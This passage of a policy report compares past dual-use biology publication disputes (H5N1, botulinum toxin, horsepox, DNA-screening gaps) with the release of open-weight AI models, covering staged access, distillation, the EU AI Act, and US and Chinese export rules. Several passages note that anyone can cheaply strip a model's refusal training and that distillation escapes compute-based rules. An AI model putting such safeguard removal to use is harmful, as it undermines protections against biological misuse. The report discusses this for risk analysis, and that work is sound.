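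Someone would also have had to decide who could read the details. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had a strong claim to them, and flu research already had a history of mistrust. Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples in 2007, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members did not agree on rules for sharing viruses and the benefits from them until 2011. The board's majority worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and cooperate less.

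Above all, the discussion began too late. The board repeated its earlier advice that scientists and funders should identify dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. Setting up a system with agreed rules and a list of approved readers would have taken far longer than the few months between the two votes.

No one has publicly linked an attack or a laboratory accident to either paper. As with open-weight models, this lack of reported harm is weak evidence against a rare and severe danger, and it cannot show which side of the board judged the risk correctly.

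### A withheld toxin sequence and a recreated virus

Withholding a detail is easier when the researchers themselves favor it and expect it to be temporary. In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. They thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. After consulting several government agencies, they and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the finding without the genetic sequence, which they intended to withhold until a treatment was available.

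Other scientists later found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Researchers published the sequence in late 2014. The authors had therefore overestimated the danger, and withholding the sequence had made it hard for outsiders to check the claim that justified withholding it. That mistake was reversible, but if they had published at once and the toxin had really been untreatable, nobody could have taken the sequence back.

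David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the work. The drug company Tonix funded it, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which has been extinct in nature since the late 1970s. They also doubted that the world needed the vaccine. Evans argued that such synthesis was already possible and that governments had to accept this.

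Two journals rejected the paper. One of them, *Science*, told the authors that the new knowledge was not enough to justify the burden of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE* then sent the manuscript to its dual-use research committee, which judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journal published the paper in January 2018. News of the experiment had been public for six months by then, so a refusal could have hidden only the methods.

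US officials could have done little to stop the horsepox work, because it took place in Canada with private money and American dual-use rules did not cover horsepox at the time. Two journals declined the paper, which left the decision to publish to the judgement of a third.

### Releasing sensitive data by tier

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, came close to what the NSABB had asked for thirteen years earlier. A Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz examined the software that companies use to check synthetic DNA orders against known hazardous sequences. They found that it often missed hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The researchers did not make any of the proteins.

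The researchers handled the problem much as computer security specialists handle a newly discovered flaw. They told screening providers and government officials about it confidentially, and spent months helping to develop and distribute improved software before they published. The improved software still missed a small share of the designs most likely to work.

The published paper describes the weakness and the repair but leaves out the most sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds that material. People must apply for access, and IBBIS checks who they are and what they intend to do. It sorts the material into tiers by danger, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous ones. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement, which *Science* accepted as a condition of access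 to the data.

This worked where the H5N1 plan had failed partly because the researchers began planning before they submitted the paper. A private organisation held the data, so they did not need a government to create a new system. The number of people with a good reason to see the data was also much smaller. If each of n approved readers independently has a chance q of leaking the material, the chance that it stays secret is

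P(no leak) = (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the material. With 50 readers, it stays secret 95% of the time, but with 1,000 readers, only 37%. A few dozen screening specialists are a manageable group, but the flu researchers, vaccine makers and health ministries with a claim to the H5N1 details would have been a much larger one. The arrangement is also new and hasn't yet faced a prominent dispute over who deserves access.

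The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight AI model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, designed its training data to exclude the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later used further training to restore a modest part of the model's missing ability with these viruses, and conclude that filtering the data is not enough on its own.

Most developers of biological AI tools have not done even that much. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. The norms that led botulinum researchers to withhold a single sequence had evidently not become standard among people who publish biological models.

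### US oversight up to late 2026

The H5N1 dispute pushed the government to look at experiments before they produced papers. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The first general policy on it came out in the same week as the board's second vote. Aftergood (2012), in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*, notes that an agency could respond to a risky project by classifying it or ending its funding. Four more policies followed:

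| Year | What changed | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded | Certain experiments with 15 agents and toxins |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions had to review them too | The same experiments |
| 2017 | The health department reviewed some projects before funding them | Work expected to create enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
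| 2024 | One policy combined the earlier reviews | A longer list of agents, and enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | A funding ban for the most dangerous work, and an independent review of borderline cases | All biological agents |

The government also stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017, while it worked out the third of these policies. Review by a health department panel then replaced the pause. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Dangerous experiments may be rare, or funders may seldom have sent them to the panel, as critics of the system believe.

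The 2024 policy had little time to take effect. NIH (2025) planned to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order calling for its replacement within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months.

#### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The 2012 policy listed almost the same seven, but they led to a review then, whereas now they can rule out funding. One of the seven is recreating an extinct agent, so the ban could cover a project like the 1918 influenza work that the board unanimously supported in 2005.

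A project is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes. If it could produce one but the risk is not substantial, a new independent body reviews it and advises the funding agency. Scientists must classify their own projects, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which a scientist reports no concern. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

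It is hard to distinguish a substantial risk from a possibility in advance. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter regulation, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, who believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects that officials had already paused under the 2025 order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

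NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had issued its own guidance and the review body existed. The body was due in mid-October and the guidance in mid-November. Harvard Medical School still told institutions to watch for the guidance in *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

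#### What the policy leaves to journals

The policy adds little control over publication. Officials can require a scientist to warn a journal before submitting a sensitive paper. They also encourage editors to consider stricter review, but editors are free to ignore this. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not intended to impede the publication of research. The government now applies its main check at the start of a project, as the NSABB had advised.

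A plan announced in December 2026 could weaken that final checkpoint. To speed up science and make results easier to check, NIH intends to require the researchers it funds to post their results as preprints, which are public drafts that have not been peer reviewed. *NIH Plans to Require Grantees to Publish Preprints of Findings* (Quinn, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that researchers would have to do so by the time they submit the paper to a journal. NIH has not yet published the draft policy, which may include an exception for sensitive work. Without one, a paper would already be public by the time a journal editor spotted a danger in it.

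The July policy also allows funding for purely computational research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The ban applies only when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that officials chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of restricting it. A team could therefore publish a model capable of designing a virus without breaking the policy, although a laboratory could lose its funding for making one.

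### How far papers resemble model weights

Publishing a dangerous finding and releasing a model's weights are most alike in that neither can be undone. Withholding can be reversed later, so it makes sense to risk withholding by mistake rather than publishing by mistake, as the botulinum researchers did. The same reasoning favours holding a model's weights back while tests are incomplete, provided that the delay is short or does little harm. It does not favour holding them back forever. The botulinum researchers set a condition for publishing, and an AI developer could do the same by naming the test result or defensive measure it is waiting for.

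Both fields also tend to review too late. By the time the NSABB saw the H5N1 papers, the experiments were over, one author had spoken about them in public and two journals wanted to publish the papers. Developers of open-weight models run their main safety tests on a finished model, when they have already spent the money and often chosen a release date. OpenAI allowed 14 working days for its outside reviewers' suggestions, and Reflection AI's safety report is dated after it published Beam. An early review of a model would have to examine the training data and the choice of teacher, because those decisions are the hardest to change later. Biology has a weak second checkpoint in the journals, but a company can upload weights without anyone else's approval.

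Rivals create the same difficulty in both fields. Two teams made airborne H5N1 viruses at about the same time, so suppressing one paper would have achieved little without the other. The horsepox authors needed only one willing journal. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse: when several parties can each take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If each of n parties independently has a chance p of judging that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is

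P(published) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If eight developers each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 57%. In practice their judgements aren't independent, because developers look at similar evidence and copy each other. Shared evidence can make them all more cautious, but it can also give each of them a reason to go ahead, as the chain of marginal comparisons showed.

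#### Skill and follow-up questions

The comparison is weaker in terms of what a reader can do. A paper on an altered virus is written for specialists, and someone without training would struggle to follow it, let alone repeat the work. Most people who could use the H5N1 methods in 2012 already worked in well-equipped laboratories. This limited the harm from publishing and probably explains some of the board majority's confidence.

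A model can explain a paper, answer questions about steps that its authors took for granted, and suggest why an attempt failed. Models have already outscored specialists on written virology questions in the tests described earlier. Chan and colleagues describe how CRISPR-GPT, a system built on language models, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Those researchers were not complete novices, however, and the larger laboratory trials described earlier found only small or uncertain gains for novices. The ability to answer follow-up questions makes a model more dangerous than a paper with the same information, but nobody knows by how much.

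For a small distilled model the difference may be slight, because its answers are usually less reliable than a peer-reviewed methods section.

Past decisions to publish or withhold findings also affect models' training data. A detail that a journal printed in 2012 could be in that data today unless the developer filtered it out, but a detail that was never made public could not. Withholding a finding therefore protects more, and publishing it does more damage, than when the NSABB voted, because published information can now reach future models as well as human readers.

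#### Redaction

The board could recommend redaction in 2011 because a paper keeps its conclusions and its methods in separate passages, so an editor can remove a table or a sequence and leave the main point intact. A model's weights can't be redacted as cleanly, because each weight contributes to many abilities and nobody can identify the ones that hold a particular fact about a virus. The closest equivalents are filtering the training data beforehand, as the Evo 2 team did, and suppressing the knowledge after training, which tends to be less durable.

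Withholding a general-purpose model also affects more people than withholding a biological finding. When the botulinum team held back one sequence, a few specialists had to wait. Dangerous biology is a very small part of what a general-purpose model contains, and withholding the weights because of it also keeps them from hospitals, translators and schools. This is a fair argument for release that has no counterpart in the H5N1 case. But it applies less to a distillate that is only slightly better than models people can already download, since its users would lose little by waiting.

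Oversight of the two fields is also unequal. Outside researchers quoted by Bettelheim and Owens complain that developers often release biological AI models without basic safety assessments, an omission they think other parts of life science would not tolerate. American biologists depend heavily on federal grants, so the government can enforce its rules by withholding funding, even when it has no power over what they publish. The companies that release most language models don't depend on such grants, so a funding ban would hardly affect them.

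AI developers can control access in a way that the NSABB could not. In 2012, the board could find no practical way to let health officials use the H5N1 details without giving them a copy that they might pass on. An AI developer can let people use a model through a hosted service and keep the weights. Such services are already ordinary commercial products, but a developer who releases the weights openly gives up this control.

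## Policy evidence: staged access, release norms and law

Developers can release a model in several stages, such as through a hosted service, before publishing its weights. This lets them look for problems while they can still act on them. Current laws do little to require staged release, especially for distilled models.

### From internal use to full release

Each step towards publication costs the developer some of its ability to see what people do with the model and to stop them:

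| Stage | What the developer can still monitor | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Every request by its own staff | The whole model |
| Vetted partners using the developer's servers | Every request, from people it knows | Any partner's access |
| Hosted service | Every request, though customers can hide who they are | Any account, or the model itself |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The training data that customers upload, and how they use the result | Any modified version |
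| Weights for approved institutions | Who received a copy, and whatever they choose to report | Future updates, and existing copies only if the holders cooperate |
| Full release | Public downloads and republished versions | Only its own copy |

A developer loses most of its control over a model when the first copy of the weights leaves its servers. In a staged release, this happens one stage before full release. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A contract can require an institution to delete its copy, but the developer has no reliable way to check that it has done so.

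Hosted stages are not fully reversible either, because customers keep the answers they received. A rival can train a student model on those answers, so a hosted stage may help that rival publish an imitation sooner.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train their own version of a model without receiving the weights. Of the hosted stages, it best previews an open release because it shows what people do when they can change the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it this way will usually not want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to observe realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted only makes sense if the developer monitors use closely and keeps every modified version on its own servers.

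Casper and colleagues also describe technical arrangements that fall between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer can split a model so that part of it runs on the user's device and part on a server, but the two parts must communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Users may also be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Locking a model to particular secure hardware requires equipment few users have. Running a model in encrypted form has so far been practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the smallest R1 distillate has.

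### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published the model in four sizes over nine months:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

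In the meantime, OpenAI shared larger versions with a few universities. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the two largest versions scored 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point scale. This small difference helped persuade OpenAI that releasing the full model would add little danger. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The delay gave researchers time to build tools for detecting the model's text, but OpenAI did not fully control how long it lasted. In August, two recent graduate students from Brown University published a replica of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

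GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence for staging the release of a model that might help with biological weapons, because a few months with little sign of misuse tell us more about the risk of spam than about the risk of a rare catastrophe. OpenAI also released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first, so each stage tested a weaker model than the one released next.

Developers of reasoning models could do the same by publishing a small distillate before its teacher. They would learn how quickly people modify the distillate and what people use it for, but not what the same people could do with the teacher. DeepSeek published R1 and all six distillates together, so it did not get this information before releasing R1.

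### Proposals for tiered access

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open under their scheme. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a controlled sandbox without receiving the weights. The three accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

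They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They observe that one company can now decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing.

Their precedents for verified downloads are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which release sensitive genetic and health data to approved researchers under security rules. These are useful examples for vetting applicants, but leaked health records harm the people they describe, while leaked weights would give everyone the ability that the restriction was meant to contain. A sandbox is therefore safer for the most dangerous models, and verified downloads suit models whose leak would be tolerable.

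In SecureBio's biology test, BioTIER, more than a quarter of the prompts are questions that a model should answer only for verified researchers. A company that hosts a model can check credentials and apply different filters to approved accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't check users' credentials, so it has to choose one response for everybody. If it trains the model to refuse these questions, honest researchers lose that help, while anyone willing to undo the training can still get it.

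These schemes work only if they set conditions for moving from one stage to the next. A company that hosts a model for three months and then publishes it regardless of what it learned has only postponed the release. It would be better for the company to state in advance which test results or reports of misuse would stop the release, and who outside the company will check them.

### What a three-month hosted stage gains

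The four-to-seven-month cyber lag that the UK AI Security Institute estimated, and that Hedlin also cites, gives defenders some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. A hosted stage lengthens that warning only until someone else publishes an equal model:

warning time = L + min(h, r)

Here L is the lag behind the closed frontier, h is the length of the hosted stage, and r is the time until a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, counted from the start of that stage. The table shows the result for a three-month stage:

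| Model's position | No rival within three months | Rival after one month | Rival on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months behind the frontier | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Four months behind | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Level with the frontier | 3 months | 1 month | None |

If no rival appears, three months of hosting increases the warning time by 43% for a model seven months behind the frontier and by 75% for one four months behind. For a model level with the frontier, those three months are the only warning, so staging matters most for the most capable open-weight releases.

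Once a rival has openly released a model with the same ability, keeping the developer's own model hosted no longer withholds that ability from anyone. The developer can still use the remaining weeks of hosting to watch for misuse and fix its model, but this protects only people who would have chosen that model over the rival's. If the rival built its model by distilling the hosted one, the hosted stage made the ability openly available sooner.

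The formula estimates how much time defenders have, but whether that is enough depends on what they need to do. Software companies can fix many flaws in three months. The Microsoft-led team needed a similar time, several months, to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, so a hosted stage could make a real difference there. Three months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. The lag may also be different in biology, as the institute warned.

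Some developers already host a model before releasing its weights, but only for a very short time. Moonshot planned an 11-day hosted stage for Kimi K3, which was long enough for a preliminary cyber assessment but not for a large human trial of biological uplift.

### How the EU AI Act reaches open weights

Özcan and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as one of the most comprehensive attempts to regulate both advanced AI and open-weight models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

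Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it, unless they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. None of these duties concerns dangerous abilities, so the exemption makes little difference to biological risk.

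The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models, including open-source developers, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is similarly capable.

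#### Counting the computing behind a distillate

A common approximation for the computing used in training is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 of its 671 billion parameters for each one, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Both are below the line.

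Distillation adds almost nothing to these totals. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption) and DeepSeek trained the Llama model on them three times, the extra training took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train the original.

It is less clear how much of the teacher's computing should count. The Act's preamble includes computing used to generate synthetic training data but doesn't mention computing used to train the model that generates it. Even if regulators added all of R1's base training to Llama's, the total would be about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model distilled from a much larger 2026 teacher could also stay below it if regulators counted only the student's training and the generation of its examples. Distillation, which makes capable models cheap, is therefore also the easiest way to avoid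 a rule based on computing.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, people who modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's distillation of Llama used about 1/400 of that threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes even less computing, so the rule does not cover the modification that matters most here.

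R1 and its distillates also qualify for a transition period, because developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Özcan and colleagues warn against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while similar open-weight models get little. The computing threshold makes that outcome likely for small distillates unless the Commission uses its power to designate individual models.

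The Act covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe. The Commission can fine a company that does business in Europe and restrict its model's availability there, but it has much less leverage over a company that only uploads weights from abroad.

### American rules

#### Review before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against banning such models but also against exempting them from requirements to reduce risk.

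The exemption seems backwards from a safety perspective, because a review can change the outcome only before the weights are published.

The government showed in the same month how much easier it is to control a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. It restored them on 1 July. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes the order as unprecedented. The order was legally contentious and cut off many customers who posed no threat, but it worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers holding the weights.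 It would have had no effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

#### Export controls and published weights

American export law generally does not cover technology that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the rule excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

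Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right points, such as before publication, while the developer has the only copy, or to the computing power needed to build the model. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data-centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

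Chip controls can slow the training of a large teacher but have little effect on distillation, which needs far less computing power. Once a strong teacher is available as a download or through a hosted service, a company with modest hardware can train students on its answers.

#### The April 2026 memorandum on distillation

The White House issued a memorandum about distillation in April 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials also suggested the government was about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, and that this suggestion set off an industry campaign in defence of open models.

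Stopping unauthorised distillation would protect American companies' investments and might slow their rivals. It would do less for safety, because safeguards can weaken during distillation with or without permission, as the R1 distillates showed. A policy aimed at biological risk would have to be based on what the student model can do and whether its weights are public, regardless of who owns the teacher model.

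#### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
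| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Approval before release is the strongest of these tools for open weights, because blocking a model does little once people have copied it. Liability for a model's unintended actions would not clearly cover deliberate misuse by a third party who removes the safeguards. All three proposals are about frontier models, so a small distilled model may fall outside them unless Congress defines "frontier model" by capability.

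A licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. If courts treated weights as speech, a requirement for approval before publication would be especially vulnerable, because American law strongly disfavors prior restraint (government orders that stop people from publishing).

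### China's draft export controls

American rules can't directly stop the publication of most leading open-weight models, because Chinese companies develop them. In October 2026, the Chinese government began to claim more control over their release. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the ministries prepare the final version.

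China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters.

The controls would treat open releases leniently. They would not cover technology that developers have already published. For future open-source releases, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences that companies would receive more or less on reporting the export, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The controls would also exclude hosted access from abroad and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Many distilled models seem to fall into that last category, and small models would be below the parameter limit anyway.

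An automatic licence gives the government notice of a release but requires no test of whether the model is safe. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, which suggests that the process is quick. The draft evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period, even though the 2.8-trillion-parameter model was above the proposed limit.

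The system could become stricter without a new law, because a ministry that issues licences automatically can start to examine applications. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials had already discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. China could use this power for safety or for commercial advantage, depending on what it chose to examine.

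### Positions on open weights

The main policy proposals differ over whether to limit open releases, improve them or guarantee more of them. All of them need to account for models published from countries that do not share the policy.

#### A ceiling on dangerous abilities

SaferAI favours restricting the open release of models above a danger threshold. This would prevent the gradual build-up of risk that can occur when each release is judged only by its marginal risk. It would not restrict most models, including distilled models too weak to reach the threshold.

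A ceiling is less effective when it binds only some developers. In the earlier invented example, eight releases raised a novice's chance of success from 3.0% to 9.4%. Suppose that a 6% ceiling binds three of the eight companies and the other five are abroad. If the foreign companies publish first, they raise the rate to 7.0% and the ceiling stops the other three from publishing. If the three domestic companies publish first, they all stay below the ceiling, and the foreign companies then raise the rate to 9.4%. A national ceiling therefore prevents some of the increase or none of it, depending on which companies publish first.

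Restricting open-weight models could also have drawbacks abroad. An essay in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow Chinese progress and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. An earlier US government study, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that restrictions could have unpredictable effects and prompt other countries to restrict open systems too. These objections are weaker against a high ceiling that few models reach than against a general ban, particularly if the country imposing the ceiling has the most capable developers. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, doubts that a general ban is even feasible.

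China and the United States may also share an interest in limiting the release of models with certain dangerous abilities. Beijing's draft would ban the export of some AI technology for cyberattacks, partly to keep it from hostile groups, and AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits the release of models with dangerous biological abilities, but a shared limit on a few abilities is easier to imagine than an agreement on open weights in general.

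#### Safer American open models

Hedlin opposes a ban and wants the United States to build safer open-weight models instead. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models meet set criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. He also wants agencies to prefer secure American open models where they need to customise or host a model themselves.

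Hedlin's plan assumes that other countries will keep publishing open models. Businesses that want an open model would have a better one to choose, and Chinese developers could adopt safeguards that American researchers invent and share. He compares this sharing with American help for Soviet and Russian nuclear safety. He also thinks China would take American proposals more seriously if the United States had frontier open models of its own to regulate, because both sides would then be giving something up.

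The plan does much less about deliberate misuse, because someone looking for dangerous help can pick the least guarded model available, wherever it comes from. It could even increase the danger, because a subsidy for frontier performance would make openly available models more capable, and nobody has shown that safeguards in a large reasoning model can survive determined modification. The safety criteria would have to include a worst-case test and a limit on dangerous abilities, or the government might fund models that increase the risk.

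Hedlin proposes that closed developers sell distillation rights to American open-weight companies. A licence could require the buyer to filter hazardous material, add safety examples and test the student model before publishing it. However, the licence would bind only the buyer, so anyone else could distil or modify the published model.

#### An antitrust safe harbour in exchange for open releases

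The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving leading American AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

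The proposal addresses a weakness of American open releases, which have been voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them. It also makes independent evaluation a condition of publication, which none of the major developers described earlier has accepted as a general rule. A company could meet its obligation with a distillate useful to businesses but much weaker than its best model, and evaluators could check that the distillate has little biological knowledge.

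However, if a schedule leads the public to expect a model every six months, an evaluator who finds a problem in the fifth month may hesitate to block the release. The arrangement therefore needs a rule that suspends the deadline after a failed evaluation and lets the company keep its legal protection. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to look for lenient evaluators.

Foreign publication limits the plan's safety benefit, though it would not defeat the commercial aim of competing with Chinese models. American companies with a safe harbour could perhaps agree on a common ceiling for dangerous abilities, if the law allowed such cooperation, but Chinese companies would not be parties to the agreement. A better American model may reduce accidental harm by attracting ordinary users away from less guarded models, but those models would stay available.

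#### Countries that depend on open weights

Many countries have no company that could build a frontier model, so they depend on others for access to one. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. Just Security makes a similar point about governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed systems.

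These users rely on models published in another jurisdiction, and that reliance is a weakness. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the American think tank CNAS treats Beijing's draft controls as a possible shift away from its long support for openness, which would affect other countries' control over their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judges that Beijing is not cutting off the supply for now but is making clear that it could. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another.

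The permanence of a release also benefits users, because a foreign government cannot take a useful model away from them. If China stopped all open releases, a hospital could keep running the model it had already downloaded, though it would get no improvements. Users of Claude had no such protection in June, when an American order to one company cut off their access to two models for more than two weeks.

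Staged access could make this inequality worse. A company that gives early access to vetted partners will find it easiest to vet institutions it already knows, which are mostly in rich countries. Laboratories elsewhere could have as good a claim to a restricted biology model as health officials in countries with H5N1 had to the withheld flu research. A fair scheme would need to accept credentials from many countries and guarantee access for a fixed period, so that a political dispute could not suddenly end it.

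Most of what these users need does not require a model with dangerous biological knowledge. A developer could filter out that knowledge and publish the resulting distillate for translation, teaching and office work, while keeping the stronger biology model on a hosted service for verified researchers in any country. Users could keep running the distillate if relations between governments deteriorated, and the developer could still withdraw access to the dangerous knowledge. However, existing experiments have not shown that such filtering works on a capable reasoning model.
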